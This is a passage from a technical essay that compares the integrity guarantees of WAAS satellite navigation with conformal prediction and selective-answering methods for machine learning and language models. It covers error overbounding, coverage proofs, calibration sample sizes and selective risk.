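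Losing a satellite can also expose a range error that the other satellites had masked, as the subset tests by Tossaint and colleagues showed. In an example from Walter and colleagues, a receiver tracks eight satellites and has a vertical protection level of 33.3 metres. A 25-metre error in the range to one satellite would shift the computed height by only 4 metres. If the receiver loses a different satellite, low on the horizon, the protection level rises to 48.6 metres, still within the approach's 50-metre limit. But the faulty satellite now has twelve times as much influence on the solution, so the same error shifts the height by 50 metres. The panel concluded that the system has to be safe for every subset of satellites a user might have. Checking computed positions alone cannot establish that, so WAAS also monitors the individual ranges, where a 25-metre error is more than ten standard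 deviations and easy to catch.

Walter and colleagues then looked for similar cases. They examined 3,726 satellite geometries, and all but two had a subset in which some satellite's influence changed by more than 40%.

### Measured errors and their tails

Threat models cover faults, but the safety case also needs a distribution for a healthy system's errors that extends far into the tails. The obvious approach is to collect a large sample, fit a Gaussian and calculate the bound from the fit.

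To illustrate the difficulty, Walter and colleagues simulated 2,900 points from a Gaussian with a variance of 1 and 100 points from a Gaussian with a variance of 4, both centred on zero. Plotted on an ordinary scale, the combined sample looks like a single bell curve with a few outliers, much like their real data. Real errors mix this way because their spread varies with conditions and is usually small but occasionally larger.

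If the units are metres, the mixture has a variance of 1.1, and a Gaussian with that variance puts the one-in-ten-million bound at 5.6 metres. The true chance of exceeding 5.6 metres is about 1 in 5,750, roughly 1,700 times the intended rate. This would probably not show in the sample, since there is a 59% chance that none of its 3,000 points lies beyond the bound. About five points should fall beyond 4 metres, where the fitted curve predicts fewer than one. That excess would hint at the problem, but five points are too few to determine how the tail continues out to one in ten million.

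Collecting more data provides only limited help. Errors that last for minutes give few independent samples, and if the mixture changes over the years, past data may not describe future errors. Outlier checks also remove some of the largest errors before anyone analyses them, which makes the tails look thinner than they are.

To solve this, the panel treated the error at any instant as Gaussian, with a mean and variance that could change within limits, and used an overbound wide enough for the worst case. In the simulated example, a Gaussian with a variance of 4 is wide enough because it assigns every large error at least as much probability as either component does. The resulting bound of 10.7 metres is safe in both conditions, but it is twice as large as necessary for 97% of the points.

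Physical knowledge can recover some of the loss. If engineers know what causes the larger variance and can tell when it is present, they can use a bound of 5.3 metres in the good condition and 10.7 metres in the bad one. For instance, large reflections mostly affect satellites low in the sky, so sorting the data by elevation angle separates errors that would otherwise be mixed. Physics can also set a maximum error even when no sample has reached it, because the number of surfaces around an antenna and how strongly they reflect limit how far reflections can shift a range measurement.

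It also tells engineers when to collect data. Data from a day or two chosen at random is no use for studying extremes. The sun's activity follows an 11-year cycle, and the panel started work near the maximum. In Nextgov's *FAA slows GPS plans* (2000), Enge said that the upper atmosphere wouldn't be as bad for another 11 years, and that the panel would use the data to refine the algorithms and prove them safe. The recordings included severe storms, but the existing data could not characterize them adequately, so the researchers had to collect more.

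The claim still rests partly on judgement. Walter and colleagues accept that nobody can know the real distribution down to one in ten million. A group of experts has to agree that the model is valid, given the physics, the data and simulations that check whether the data are consistent with the physics.

### The service record

WAAS has operated long enough to compare its error bounds with measured errors. In *Integrity for Non-Aviation Users* (GPS World), Pullen, Walter and Enge examined the FAA's quarterly records from January 2004 to September 2010. The reference stations had recorded a position error and a protection level every second, for a total of about 4.25 billion samples. Because errors persist from one second to the next, they guessed that it takes between 30 and 150 seconds to get an independent sample, which leaves roughly 28 million to 140 million independent samples.

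The protection level at the place and time of each quarter's largest vertical error averaged 5.38 times that error. For horizontal errors, the average was 5.21 times. In the last quarter of the study, the largest vertical error was 7 metres, at Barrow in Alaska, and the lowest protection levels were 10 to 15 metres.

A ratio above five is much more than a tight bound would produce. Each quarter had an estimated one million or more independent samples. If errors were Gaussian and the protection level were exactly the one-in-ten-million bound, the largest error in a million samples would typically come within about 10% of it. WAAS's bounds are therefore very conservative under usual conditions. Before service began, the Independent Review Board's *Executive Summary IRB on FAA's WAAS* (2001) had already judged the integrity calculation conservative by a factor of two or more and warned that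 users would often be denied perfectly acceptable service.

The FAA has reported no misleading-information event since it made the WAAS signal public in August 2000. With 95% confidence, 28 million independent samples without a failure would put the average failure rate below about one in 9 million, and 140 million would put it below one in 47 million. These limits are close to the requirement or better, but they assume that every station is independent. Stations often track the same satellites, and a bad clock on one satellite affects every station tracking it. WAAS also computes its corrections from these stations' measurements, so errors may be smaller at the stations than for an aircraft between them. And a seven-year average is weak evidence about the few hours when the risk was highest, which is when the requirement is hardest to meet.

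FAA's *Wide Area Augmentation System Performance Analysis Report* (2026) records no misleading-information events in about 320 million samples from 41 sites between October and December 2025. It counts an event whenever the error exceeds the protection level and WAAS does not correct the problem within 6.2 seconds. The lowest ratio of protection level to largest error was 2.97 for horizontal errors, at Puerto Vallarta in Mexico, and 3.74 for vertical errors, at Kotzebue in Alaska. FAA calculates these ratios only at the moment of the largest error, so a smaller error could have come closer to exceeding a much lower protection level without affecting them.

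WAAS also broadcast about 155 satellite alerts during the quarter, or 1.7 a day. It sends an alert when a correction's error may now exceed the published bound, and receivers then give the satellite less weight or drop it. Part of the system's safety therefore comes from monitors that intervene almost every day.

The figure of one in ten million comes from an argument. The service record can support the figure but could not have established it. The argument uses physics to limit how the errors can behave, data from bad conditions to estimate their size, and conservative models to cover what the physics and data leave uncertain. Monitoring then continues in order to detect signs that any of this is no longer true.

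### Faults missing from the list

A claim of one failure in ten million can be wrong even if every calculation behind it is right. Yan and colleagues warn that if a model omits a fault or a correlation, or assumes the wrong tail for the error distribution, its result may have little to do with real operation.

Dependence between failures is especially easy to overlook because assuming independence makes the calculated risk so much lower. Suppose two ground receivers each fail once in 10,000 approaches. If the failures are independent, both receivers fail together once in 100 million approaches. But if just one failure in a hundred has a cause that affects both, such as a shared software bug, they fail together about once in a million. Pullen and colleagues argue that real satellites and receivers are often similar or identical, so a failure in one is evidence of a weakness in the rest. They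 also criticize aviation's focus on worst cases, which can take so much time that engineers neglect simpler threats they have dismissed as improbable.

Yan and colleagues propose assessing the credibility of a risk claim separately from the claim itself, by asking whether the evidence and modelling justify it. Engineers can do some of this with statistics. Where the true position is known, they can compare the squared errors with the variance the system reported. During operation, they can compare each new measurement with the system's prediction of it. Both tests are good at detecting a variance that is too small, but they provide little information about the tails. The Gaussian fitted to the panel's mixture has the right variance and would pass the first test on average, although its bound fails 1,700 times as often as it should.

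The field relies on reviewers to look for faults in the parts of the argument that statistics cannot test. The Inspector General recommended that a scientific group with no financial interest in WAAS review the programme. FAA set up the Independent Review Board, which examined the panel's work in the second half of 2000, endorsed it, and advised FAA to keep the panel at least until the system entered service. Such a review can find a threat the model has missed, but it cannot prove that none remains. Yan and colleagues note that a single hazardous event would not show that the model is wrong either, because a correct model also predicts an occasional failure. Investigators would have to work out whether the event was part of the risk already allowed for or came from something the model had left out.

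## What do conformal prediction and selective answering guarantee?

The safety case for WAAS needed a list of threats, error distributions that covered rare, large errors, and experts to judge whether both were sound. Engineers rarely have such a list or such distributions for a neural network that reads traffic signs, but they may have thousands of labelled photographs. Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to decide how large a set of answers must be, and selective answering uses them to set the confidence below which a model abstains.

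### From scores to sets of answers

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, which Papadopoulos and colleagues described in 2002. It starts with a trained model and a calibration set of n labelled cases that played no part in the training. The user also picks α, the tolerable chance that a set will miss the truth. The recipe, as given by Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, has four steps:

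1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is high when answer y fits input x badly. For a classifier, a simple choice is 1 minus the probability the model gives to y.
2. Compute the score of the correct answer for every calibration case.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q̂, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new input, output every answer with a score of at most q̂.

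Suppose a sign classifier has 19 calibration photographs and α is 10%. Then k is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th smallest score is 0.83, the prediction set for a new photograph contains every sign that the model gives a probability of at least 17%. For a blurred photograph, the model might give 55% to a 50 speed limit, 30% to an 80 limit and 10% to a 60 limit, so the set contains the 50 and 80 limits. If the model gives 97% to a stop sign in a clear photograph, the set contains only the stop sign.

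The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. An overconfident model sometimes gives the correct answer a very low probability, which leads to high calibration scores. These raise the threshold, which makes the sets larger. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores were random noise, the sets would be random selections of labels, useless but still large enough to include the right one as often as guaranteed.

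### The proof by ranks

Conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage, meaning that its prediction set contains the correct answer with probability at least 1 − α, averaged over all cases. The proof uses only the rank order of the scores.

Call the calibration scores S₁ to Sₙ, and let Sₙ₊₁ be the score of the new case's correct answer, which nobody knows yet. The set contains that answer exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q̂. Since q̂ is the k-th smallest calibration score, this happens exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores (assuming no ties, which could only raise the coverage). If the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, then

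P(the set contains the correct answer) = k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

In the example, this is 18/20, or exactly 90%. Without ties, rounding k up puts the coverage at most 1/(n + 1) above its target.

The proof uses exchangeability once, to make every rank equally likely. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates define a sequence as exchangeable if reordering it leaves its joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable. Dependent values can be too, such as draws without replacement. Two values, each 0 or 1, that differ three-quarters of the time are also exchangeable if 0 followed by 1 is as likely as 1 followed by 0.

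Several common practices break this condition. If the model has trained on the calibration cases, it will fit them better than new ones, and the threshold will be too low. In an exercise from Angelopoulos and colleagues, a user calibrates two models and keeps the one with the smaller error on the calibration set. The guarantee no longer applies, because the choice favours a model that happened to do well on those cases.

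Video is also difficult, because neighbouring frames resemble each other more than distant ones. *Assurance Monitoring of Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems Using Inductive Conformal Prediction* (Boursinos and Koutsoukos, 2021) reports that the method does worse on sequential data, but attributes this to single frames containing only part of the necessary information.

### Luck in the calibration set

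The promised 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases. A user has only one calibration set, and the coverage it gives may be higher or lower than the average.

For independent cases with continuous scores, coverage follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. This is because each score's percentile in the true distribution of scores is uniform between 0 and 1, and coverage equals the percentile of q̂, which is the k-th smallest of n such values. The mean coverage is k/(n + 1) and the variance is about α(1 − α)/(n + 2), so four times as many cases roughly halve the standard deviation.

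With 19 calibration cases and a 90% target, the standard deviation of coverage across calibration sets is 6.5 percentage points, and about one set in twelve gives coverage below 80%. With 1,000 cases, coverage lies between 88% and 92% about 96% of the time, according to *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024). Angelopoulos and Bates suggest that 1,000 cases are enough for most purposes. Measuring coverage on a finite test set adds more chance variation, as *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) notes. If the true coverage is 90%, a test on 100 cases could easily show anything from 84% to 96%.

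A bound in expectation applies to the average over calibration sets. A user who wants more assurance can use a high-probability bound, which fails for at most a small share δ of calibration sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues obtain one by using the Beta distribution to set a stricter threshold. With 1,000 calibration cases, a 90% target and δ of 5%, the user takes the 916th smallest score instead of the 901st. This stronger bound requires independent cases, since exchangeability alone does not ensure that the calibration scores resemble future ones.

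The two kinds of bound can differ greatly. In full conformal prediction, an older version that requires more computation, the user retrains the model for every candidate answer and needs no separate calibration set. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score for which, with a 90% target and plenty of data, nearly one data set in ten gives no coverage at all, though average coverage is still 90%. They consider the score highly artificial, but it satisfies every condition of the marginal guarantee.

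### Intervals that vary in width

When the answer is a number, the simplest score is the absolute error, |y − f(x)|, where f(x) is the model's prediction. Every interval is then f(x) ± q̂, equally wide for easy and hard cases. A normalised score divides the error by an estimate of its typical size:

s(x, y) = |y − f(x)| / σ̂(x), which gives the interval f(x) ± q̂·σ̂(x).

Suppose a model predicts journey times, and σ̂ is 2 minutes for a quiet road and 10 minutes for a city at rush hour. If q̂ is 2.1, the intervals are ±4.2 minutes for the quiet road and ±21 minutes for the city.

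A protection level also multiplies a standard deviation by a factor, which is 5.3 for a single Gaussian error and a risk of one in ten million. That factor depends on the Gaussian shape, whereas conformal prediction computes its multiplier, q̂, from the calibration cases, which automatically corrects some errors in σ̂. If every σ̂ were half its correct value, the scores and q̂ would both double and the intervals would stay the same. If σ̂ were too small only at rush hour, the rush-hour intervals would be too narrow and the others wider than necessary. Average coverage would still meet the target, but coverage at rush hour would fall below it.

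Angelopoulos and Bates generally prefer another score, based on a model that predicts quantiles of the answer, such as the 5th and 95th percentiles, because a standard deviation may have no fixed relation to the quantiles that matter for coverage. The conformal step moves both ends of the predicted interval outwards or inwards by q̂.

### Errors among the answers given

A system can also use a prediction set to decide when to abstain. *Assurance Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Boursinos and Koutsoukos, 2020) describes a monitor that accepts a traffic sign classification if the set contains exactly one sign. If the set contains several, the monitor rejects the input and raises an alarm. An empty set means that no sign fits well, perhaps because the input is unlike anything in the training data.

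Marginal coverage does not guarantee an error rate of α among accepted answers. It limits the miss rate across all cases, including those the monitor rejects. With α at 5%, the prediction sets for 1,000 photographs should miss the right sign about 50 times. If the monitor accepts only sets that contain a single sign, and only 200 photographs produce one, all 50 misses could be among those 200, giving an error rate of 25%. In general, the error rate among accepted answers can be as high as α divided by the share of cases the monitor answers.

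Geifman and El-Yaniv, in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), bound the error rate among answered cases directly. For a given confidence threshold, they count the calibration cases that the model would answer, m, and its errors among them, e. The upper bound b is the error rate at which e or fewer errors would have a probability of only δ:

Σⱼ₌₀ᵉ C(m, j) bʲ (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from m. With 3 errors in 500 answers, the observed error rate is 0.6%, and the 95% upper bound is 1.5%.

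That bound is valid for a threshold fixed in advance. A user who tries many thresholds and keeps the best is likely to pick one that made few errors on the calibration set by chance, so each attempt must use only part of δ. Geifman and El-Yaniv keep the number of attempts small by halving the search range each time. With 1,000 calibration cases, they need about ten attempts, each with a δ of 0.5%, and the bound for 3 errors in 500 rises to 2.2%. A receiver divides its allowed false-alert probability among its tests for the same reason.

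A later method, Learn then Test, extends this approach to other losses, meaning any bounded measures of harm from one output. For each candidate setting of the system, it tests the hypothesis that the average loss exceeds α. It then corrects for the number of tests, so that the chance of wrongly approving any setting is at most δ. The user may choose any approved setting, such as the one with the highest answer rate.

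The settings can involve more than one parameter. *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for medical summaries, uses Learn then Test to control omissions with a grid of two parameters. It tests the settings in an order fixed beforehand, which allows each test to use the full δ as long as testing stops at the first failure.

### Risk control in expectation

Conformal risk control also handles losses other than a missed answer, but bounds them in expectation. Suppose that each loss is between 0 and 1 and never rises as a parameter λ becomes more cautious. The method chooses the least cautious λ for which

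(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on calibration case i. The expected loss on the next case is then at most α. *CARE* uses this method for hallucinations, with a single parameter.

If the next case's loss were known, the user could pick the least cautious λ that keeps the average loss of all n + 1 cases within α. Because the cases are exchangeable, the next case would be no worse on average than the others, so its expected loss would also be within α. Since its loss is unknown, the method assumes the maximum of 1. This can only make λ more cautious, which cannot increase the loss, so the expected loss stays within α.

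This suits selective answering if the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right answer or an abstention. Raising the confidence threshold can turn wrong answers into abstentions but never the reverse. With 999 calibration cases and α at 5%, the user picks the lowest threshold that leaves at most 49 wrong answers. This choice bounds the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer.

Raising the threshold for answering can increase the error rate among answered questions. If a model answers ten questions and gets two wrong, its error rate is 20%. A slightly higher threshold might remove one correct answer, leaving two errors in nine, or 22%. The method's guarantee assumes that more caution never increases the loss, and it can fail badly when that assumption is false.

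*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) replaces that assumption with stability, a measure of how much the loss changes when one case is removed from the calibration set. The paper assigns a loss of α to an abstention, 0 to a correct answer and 1 to a wrong answer, so the average loss is at most α exactly when the error rate among answered cases is at most α. For a threshold chosen this way, the expected loss can exceed α by at most a stability term β. This term is small if the model ranks its answers well, because removing one case then barely moves the threshold.

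Angelopoulos tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 1,000 calibration images and a target of 90% accuracy among answered cases. The estimated β was 0.006. Accuracy was slightly below 90% without a correction for β and slightly above it with the correction. Learn then Test, with δ at 10%, was more conservative and its results varied more. The correction relies on an estimate of β from resampled calibration data, and he leaves a proof for that estimate to future work. Because β applies to a loss averaged over all cases, its effect on the answered ones grows as the answer rate falls. At an answer rate of 60%, an excess of 0.006 would allow one extra percentage point of errors among the answers.

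*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) addresses losses that have no adjustable threshold. It adjusts the policy, the rule a system uses to choose its actions, through a parameter calibrated on data from a policy known to be safe.

Conformal risk control can also be more cautious than necessary because it assumes the worst loss for the unseen case. Bai and Ramdas (2026), in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, calculate how much of the permitted risk this leaves unused. They add each possible new case to the calibration set and treat each of the resulting n + 1 cases in turn as the unseen one. The total loss is usually below the permitted (n + 1)α, so they divide the difference equally among the cases and choose a less cautious λ. They prove that the new setting is valid for any exchangeable data and never more cautious than the original.

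In a test on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with 50 calibration images and a 15% risk target, ordinary conformal risk control had an average risk of 14.21%. Repeating the improvement raised it to 14.95% and reduced the average prediction set from 10.77 labels to 8.92. This required extra computation and removed nearly all the slack below the target, which might have absorbed a small departure from exchangeability. The allowance for the unseen case also shrinks as calibration sets grow, so the improvement can recover less with thousands of cases than with 50.

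| Method | What it bounds | Type of bound | Required of the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | Misses among all cases | In expectation | Exchangeable |
| Split conformal prediction, stricter threshold | Misses among all cases | High probability | Independent |
| Geifman and El-Yaniv | Errors among answered cases | High probability | Independent |
| Learn then Test | Any bounded loss over all cases, or errors among answered ones | High probability | Independent |
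| Conformal risk control | Average loss over all cases, if caution never increases it | In expectation | Exchangeable |
| Angelopoulos's extension | Errors among answered cases | In expectation, with an excess that depends on β | Exchangeable |

### The cost of one in ten million

All these methods count errors in labelled data, so the size of the data set limits how small a risk they can certify. Split conformal prediction needs n ≥ 1/α − 1, where n is the number of calibration cases and α is the target miss rate. With fewer cases, the threshold is infinite and the prediction set contains every possible answer. A miss rate of one in ten million requires at least 9,999,999 calibration cases.

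Even with that many calibration cases, the miss rate is bounded only on average over possible calibration sets. The threshold is then the largest score in the calibration set, so it depends on a single case. With n calibration cases, the chance that the true miss rate exceeds one in ten million is (1 − 10⁻⁷)ⁿ, or about 37%.

Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 30 million cases. The same calculation gives the number of independent, error-free trials needed to show, with 95% confidence, that a failure rate is below p. If the true rate were p, the chance of n error-free trials would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 0.05 when n ≈ 3/p for small p.

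| Target rate | Calibration cases for a finite threshold | Error-free trials for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10 million | 9,999,999 | About 30 million |

A perfect score on 300 test questions supports only the claim that the error rate is below about 1%. Supporting a rate below one in ten million takes 30 million trials with no errors, or about 47 million with one error. WAAS could collect billions of samples because a receiver at a surveyed position measures its own errors automatically. If a person took a minute to label each case, 30 million labels would take about 250 working years.

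These figures are for single outputs, whereas integrity risk applies to a whole operation. For m independent new cases, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the chance that every set contains the truth is at least (1 − α)ᵐ and approaches that value as the calibration set grows. With α at 1%, 100 sets would all contain the truth only about 37% of the time. A 150-second approach with one independent output per second would need about 1.5 billion calibration cases to keep the total risk to one in ten million. Real errors often persist from one second to the next, so there would be fewer separate chances to fail.

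Navigation engineers avoid these numbers by adding assumptions about how often faults occur and how errors larger than any in their data are distributed. Conformal prediction doesn't need an error distribution or a list of faults, so it can be used on models whose errors nobody can describe. However, it provides no way to extrapolate beyond the data.

Walter and colleagues simulated 3,000 errors to illustrate heavy tails. From those errors, split conformal prediction could give a bound with a miss rate of one in 3,001, equal to the largest error in the sample, typically around 5 metres. For a miss rate of one in ten million, it would give an infinite interval. The WAAS panel's overbound at that rate was finite, 10.7 metres, but only because the panel knew the spread of the wider Gaussian in the mixture.

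## Which parts of the two frameworks correspond?

Navigation receivers and conformal methods both attach a bound to an output, and both can withhold the output when the bound is too large. The table pairs their terms. An exact match means the two quantities have the same mathematical form. A partial match works only for some outputs or loses part of the meaning. A missing match means the usual conformal and selective methods have no equivalent to the navigation requirement.

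| Navigation | Closest counterpart | Match | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection level | Size of the prediction set | Partial | The half-width of an interval is a distance, like a protection level, but the number of answers in a set is not |
| Alert limit | Tolerable error | Partial | A numerical answer can have a tolerance, but most text has no scale on which to set one |
| Integrity risk | Unflagged error rate, the share of all questions that get a wrong answer and no warning | Exact, leaving time aside | Both are the probability of an error and no warning together |
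| Availability | Answer rate | Partial | Both are shares, but orbits make many outages predictable, while a model usually has to see the question first |
| Continuity | Completing a task once begun | Missing | The methods treat each question separately |
| Time to alert | The last point at which a warning is useful | Missing | Coverage does not involve time |

### Abstention as the set of all answers

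The integrity requirement limits the probability that the error exceeds the protection level without an alert. Conformal coverage limits the probability that a set misses the truth, and alerts do not come into it. *Advanced RAIM* offers a definition that removes this difference. Let PL* equal the protection level when all the receiver's tests pass, and infinity when any test fails. No error exceeds infinity, so the error can exceed PL* only when there is no alert:

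P(error > PL*) = P(error > protection level, and no alert) ≤ P_HMI

The interval x̂ ± PL* therefore contains the true position with probability at least 1 − P_HMI. This guarantee has the same form as marginal coverage, with P_HMI in place of α. After an alert, the interval includes every possible position, so it must contain the true one but gives the crew no information.

The conformal counterpart is a set of all possible answers. Unlike traffic signs, the possible replies to an open question cannot all be listed. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) solves this with a label called "Everything Else", which stands for all the answers that did not come up when a language model was sampled several times. A set that includes this label always contains the correct answer, so including it amounts to abstaining.

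Whether a set needs the label depends on the probability that the right answer has not come up yet. The method estimates this probability as the share of samples whose answer occurred only once. If seven samples contain one answer four times and three other answers once each, the estimate is 3/7. At 95% target coverage on GSM8K, a collection of arithmetic word problems, the method needed the label in 16% of its sets. Two earlier methods needed it in 61% and 70% with the same average number of samples. All three came close to the target coverage, so coverage alone is a poor measure of how useful the sets are.

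A bound can also be finite but too large to use. Hu and colleagues treat a protection level above the alert limit as a valid bound on the error, even though the operation is unavailable. Similarly, a prediction set containing two drugs may well include the right one but does not settle which to give. Withholding such sets cannot add unflagged errors. Usefulness depends on whether the bound is small enough, not on its average size. On an approach with a 35-metre alert limit, cutting the protection level from 20 to 15 metres does not affect availability, while cutting it from 36 to 34 restores the service. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies the same logic to prediction sets. In tests on images and multiple-choice questions, its method could often reduce the share of sets with more than one answer by about a fifth, though it made sets slightly larger on average.

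P_HMI and α correspond only in form, since P_HMI rests on error models and a list of faults, while α rests on exchangeability. Yan and colleagues warn that an interval with well-supported coverage is not automatically a protection bound. An integrity requirement also specifies the operation, how long it lasts and how soon a warning must come.

### Errors per question and errors per answer

Both bounds limit the joint probability that an error occurs and no warning is given. The error rate among the answers a system releases can be higher than that, as with the traffic sign monitor. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) call the joint probability generalized risk and the error rate among released answers selective risk.

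Suppose a model has 10% miscoverage, meaning its answer sets omit the correct answer for 100 of 1,000 questions. It gives a single answer to 500 questions and abstains on the rest by returning the full set of possible answers. Full sets always contain the correct answer, so all 100 misses are among the 500 single answers, which have an error rate of 20%.

For questions with two possible answers, Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, turn this reasoning into a formula:

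error rate among single answers = (α − share of empty sets) / share of single-answer sets

An empty set never contains the right answer, but the model does not release an answer for it, so empty sets count towards α without misleading anyone. If 40 of the 1,000 sets were empty and 500 still held a single answer, the error rate among those 500 answers would be 12%. Users can count empty and single-answer sets without knowing the right answers, so they can estimate this rate from unlabelled data. The formula holds exactly for a version of conformal prediction that is given the true label after every case. With a fixed calibration set, it needs a correction for chance variation in that set. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that several earlier papers had used wrong formulas or left out the correction.

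Boursinos and Koutsoukos describe a single-answer set as a confident prediction with error rate α. But when many sets contain several answers, the error rate among released answers can be much higher than the rate across all sets. When they tested their monitor on traffic signs, with α at 1% and one of their scoring methods, 1.1% of the sets missed the right sign and 3.5% contained several signs. At most 1.14% of the released answers were therefore wrong, which is close to α. They also tested the monitor on a robot that follows a wall by choosing among four movements. With another scoring method and the same α, only 0.9% of the sets missed the right movement, but 93.9% contained several movements. If all the misses were among the remaining 6.1%, about 15% of the released answers were wrong.

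The gap is also large for language models on hard problems. Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, trained a small model to finish mathematics problems within a fixed length, then used conformal risk control to decide which answers to submit. Their confidence score is an average over the 10% of words and symbols in the answer to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities. On one set of competition problems, filtering cut wrong submissions from 30.3% to 5.8% of all problems, below the 6.5% target. But the model submitted right answers to only 16.7% of the problems, so about 26% of its submissions were wrong, compared with 51% before filtering.

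The joint risk is close to the risk among offered positions when a receiver rarely alerts. If it withholds 1% of positions, the risk among those it offers is at most about 1% higher than the joint risk. A model that abstains on nine questions in ten can have an error rate among its answers ten times its joint error rate. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* uses the same joint formula to define integrity risk for camera-based landing, so if a camera system rejected most of its images, its joint risk would also understate the risk among the images it accepted.

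Traub and colleagues recommend selective risk for telling a patient how far to trust an answer the system has released, and generalized risk for comparing whole systems. When they based their comparison on generalized risk, the ranking of methods changed on five of six data sets.

Some methods directly control the error rate among the questions a system answers. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe how to restore coverage for selected cases by computing the threshold only from calibration cases that pass the same selection. *LEC* (2025) constrains an ordinary average, as Angelopoulos's extension of conformal risk control does, to avoid dividing by an unknown answer rate. It also covers systems that pass questions on to another model.

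This stronger guarantee requires more evidence. Chen and Li calculate that with ten candidate thresholds, certifying with 90% confidence that the error rate among answers is below 10% requires at least 44 accepted calibration answers, all correct. On the competition problems, only 3 of 72 combinations of model, length limit and target were certified, each at a target of 30%.

### Answer rate and continuity

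Conformal guarantees, unlike aviation's requirements, usually allow a system that never answers. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, rule this out by certifying three quantities together: the error rate among answers, a minimum answer rate, and the system's net value after subtracting a penalty for abstentions. If no threshold meets the requirements, the procedure reports that the task is infeasible. On one image collection, it certified answer rates up to 22 percentage points higher than a standard method did, but on another it had no advantage.

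Even this certificate doesn't cover continuity. A model that answers 95% of questions has only a 36% chance of finishing a 20-step task without interruption, if its abstentions are independent. The continuity limit for an LPV-200 approach allows about 8 interruptions in 100,000 approaches of 150 seconds. To match that over 20 steps, the model could abstain only about once in 250,000 steps.

Abstentions are unlikely to be independent, since a hard task tends to be hard at every step. A larger share of tasks would therefore finish than if abstentions were independent, and it would be easier to predict which ones won't. Aviation's definition of continuity assumes that the service was predicted to last throughout the operation. An AI system could similarly decline a task at the start if it expected to abstain halfway.

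### An alert limit for a text answer

For a drug dose, an alert limit can work much as it does in navigation. Suppose a model recommends doses for a drug where an error of up to 5 mg is tolerable. For one patient the conformal interval is 50 ± 4 mg, and for another it is 50 ± 7 mg. The system releases the first dose and withholds the second. If α is 10%, the probability that it releases a dose that is off by more than 5 mg is at most 10%, averaged over all patients. (A real system would need a far smaller α.)

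This depends on intervals that vary from patient to patient. With a constant-width interval, the system releases either every dose or none. Suppose half of the patients are easy and half are hard, errors are Gaussian, and 90% intervals for the two groups would be ±4 and ±7 mg. A constant interval with 90% coverage overall would be about ±5.7 mg. With a 5 mg tolerance, the system would withhold every dose, although 96% of the easy patients' doses would be within tolerance. With a 6 mg tolerance, it would release every dose, and about 16% of the hard patients' doses would be off by more than 6 mg.

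The choice of drug has no such tolerance. Drugs with similar names may have very different effects, and drugs with different names may be interchangeable. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression* (2025) explains the general difficulty. A conformal score acts as a radius around the model's prediction, and building the set requires listing every output within that radius. This is feasible for numbers or multiple-choice answers, but not for open text. Noorani and colleagues add that people can define distances between texts, but the resulting sets are too large and shapeless to write down.

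Most tests of language models score each answer as right or wrong, which amounts to an alert limit of zero. These tests give the same score to an answer that misspells a drug name and one that could cause a fatal drug interaction.

### Severity scales as a substitute

The alert limit could be a level of harm instead of a distance. Hospitals already classify medication errors by harm. In *A cost–benefit analysis of hospital-wide medication reviews*, pharmacists used an index with nine categories, from circumstances that could lead to an error (A), through errors without harm (B to D) and with harm (E to H), to death (I). A designer could set the alert limit at category E and assign a loss of 1 to any unflagged error at or above it, and 0 to everything else. Conformal risk control would then bound the rate of unflagged harmful errors. Grading the loss by severity is less suitable because it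 would bound only the average loss. If a minor error counted as 0.01 and a fatal one as 1, a system could offset one death by avoiding a hundred minor errors.

Aviation also has a severity scale, but applies it to operations. *Advanced RAIM* classes exceeding the error bound as "hazardous" on a precision approach and as "major" in cruising flight, where it gets less scrutiny. Experts set the severity once for each operation, and the receiver then works only with distances in metres. Wrong answers to medical questions can range from harmless to fatal within a single use of an AI system, so someone has to rate each one.

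*Retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability in text-based radiology question answering* comes close to setting the severity of errors in advance. Two radiologists and a senior trainee rated the likely consequences of every wrong option in 169 multiple-choice questions without knowing which options the models had picked. Nobody can rate every possible wrong answer to an open question beforehand.

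Raters also disagree about harm. In *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses*, 110 nurses rated a mislabelled specimen as moderate harm and 103 rated it as a sentinel event, a term for the most serious incidents. *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, a study of answers about bone stress injuries, found that reviewers agreed less on harm than on any other quality they scored.

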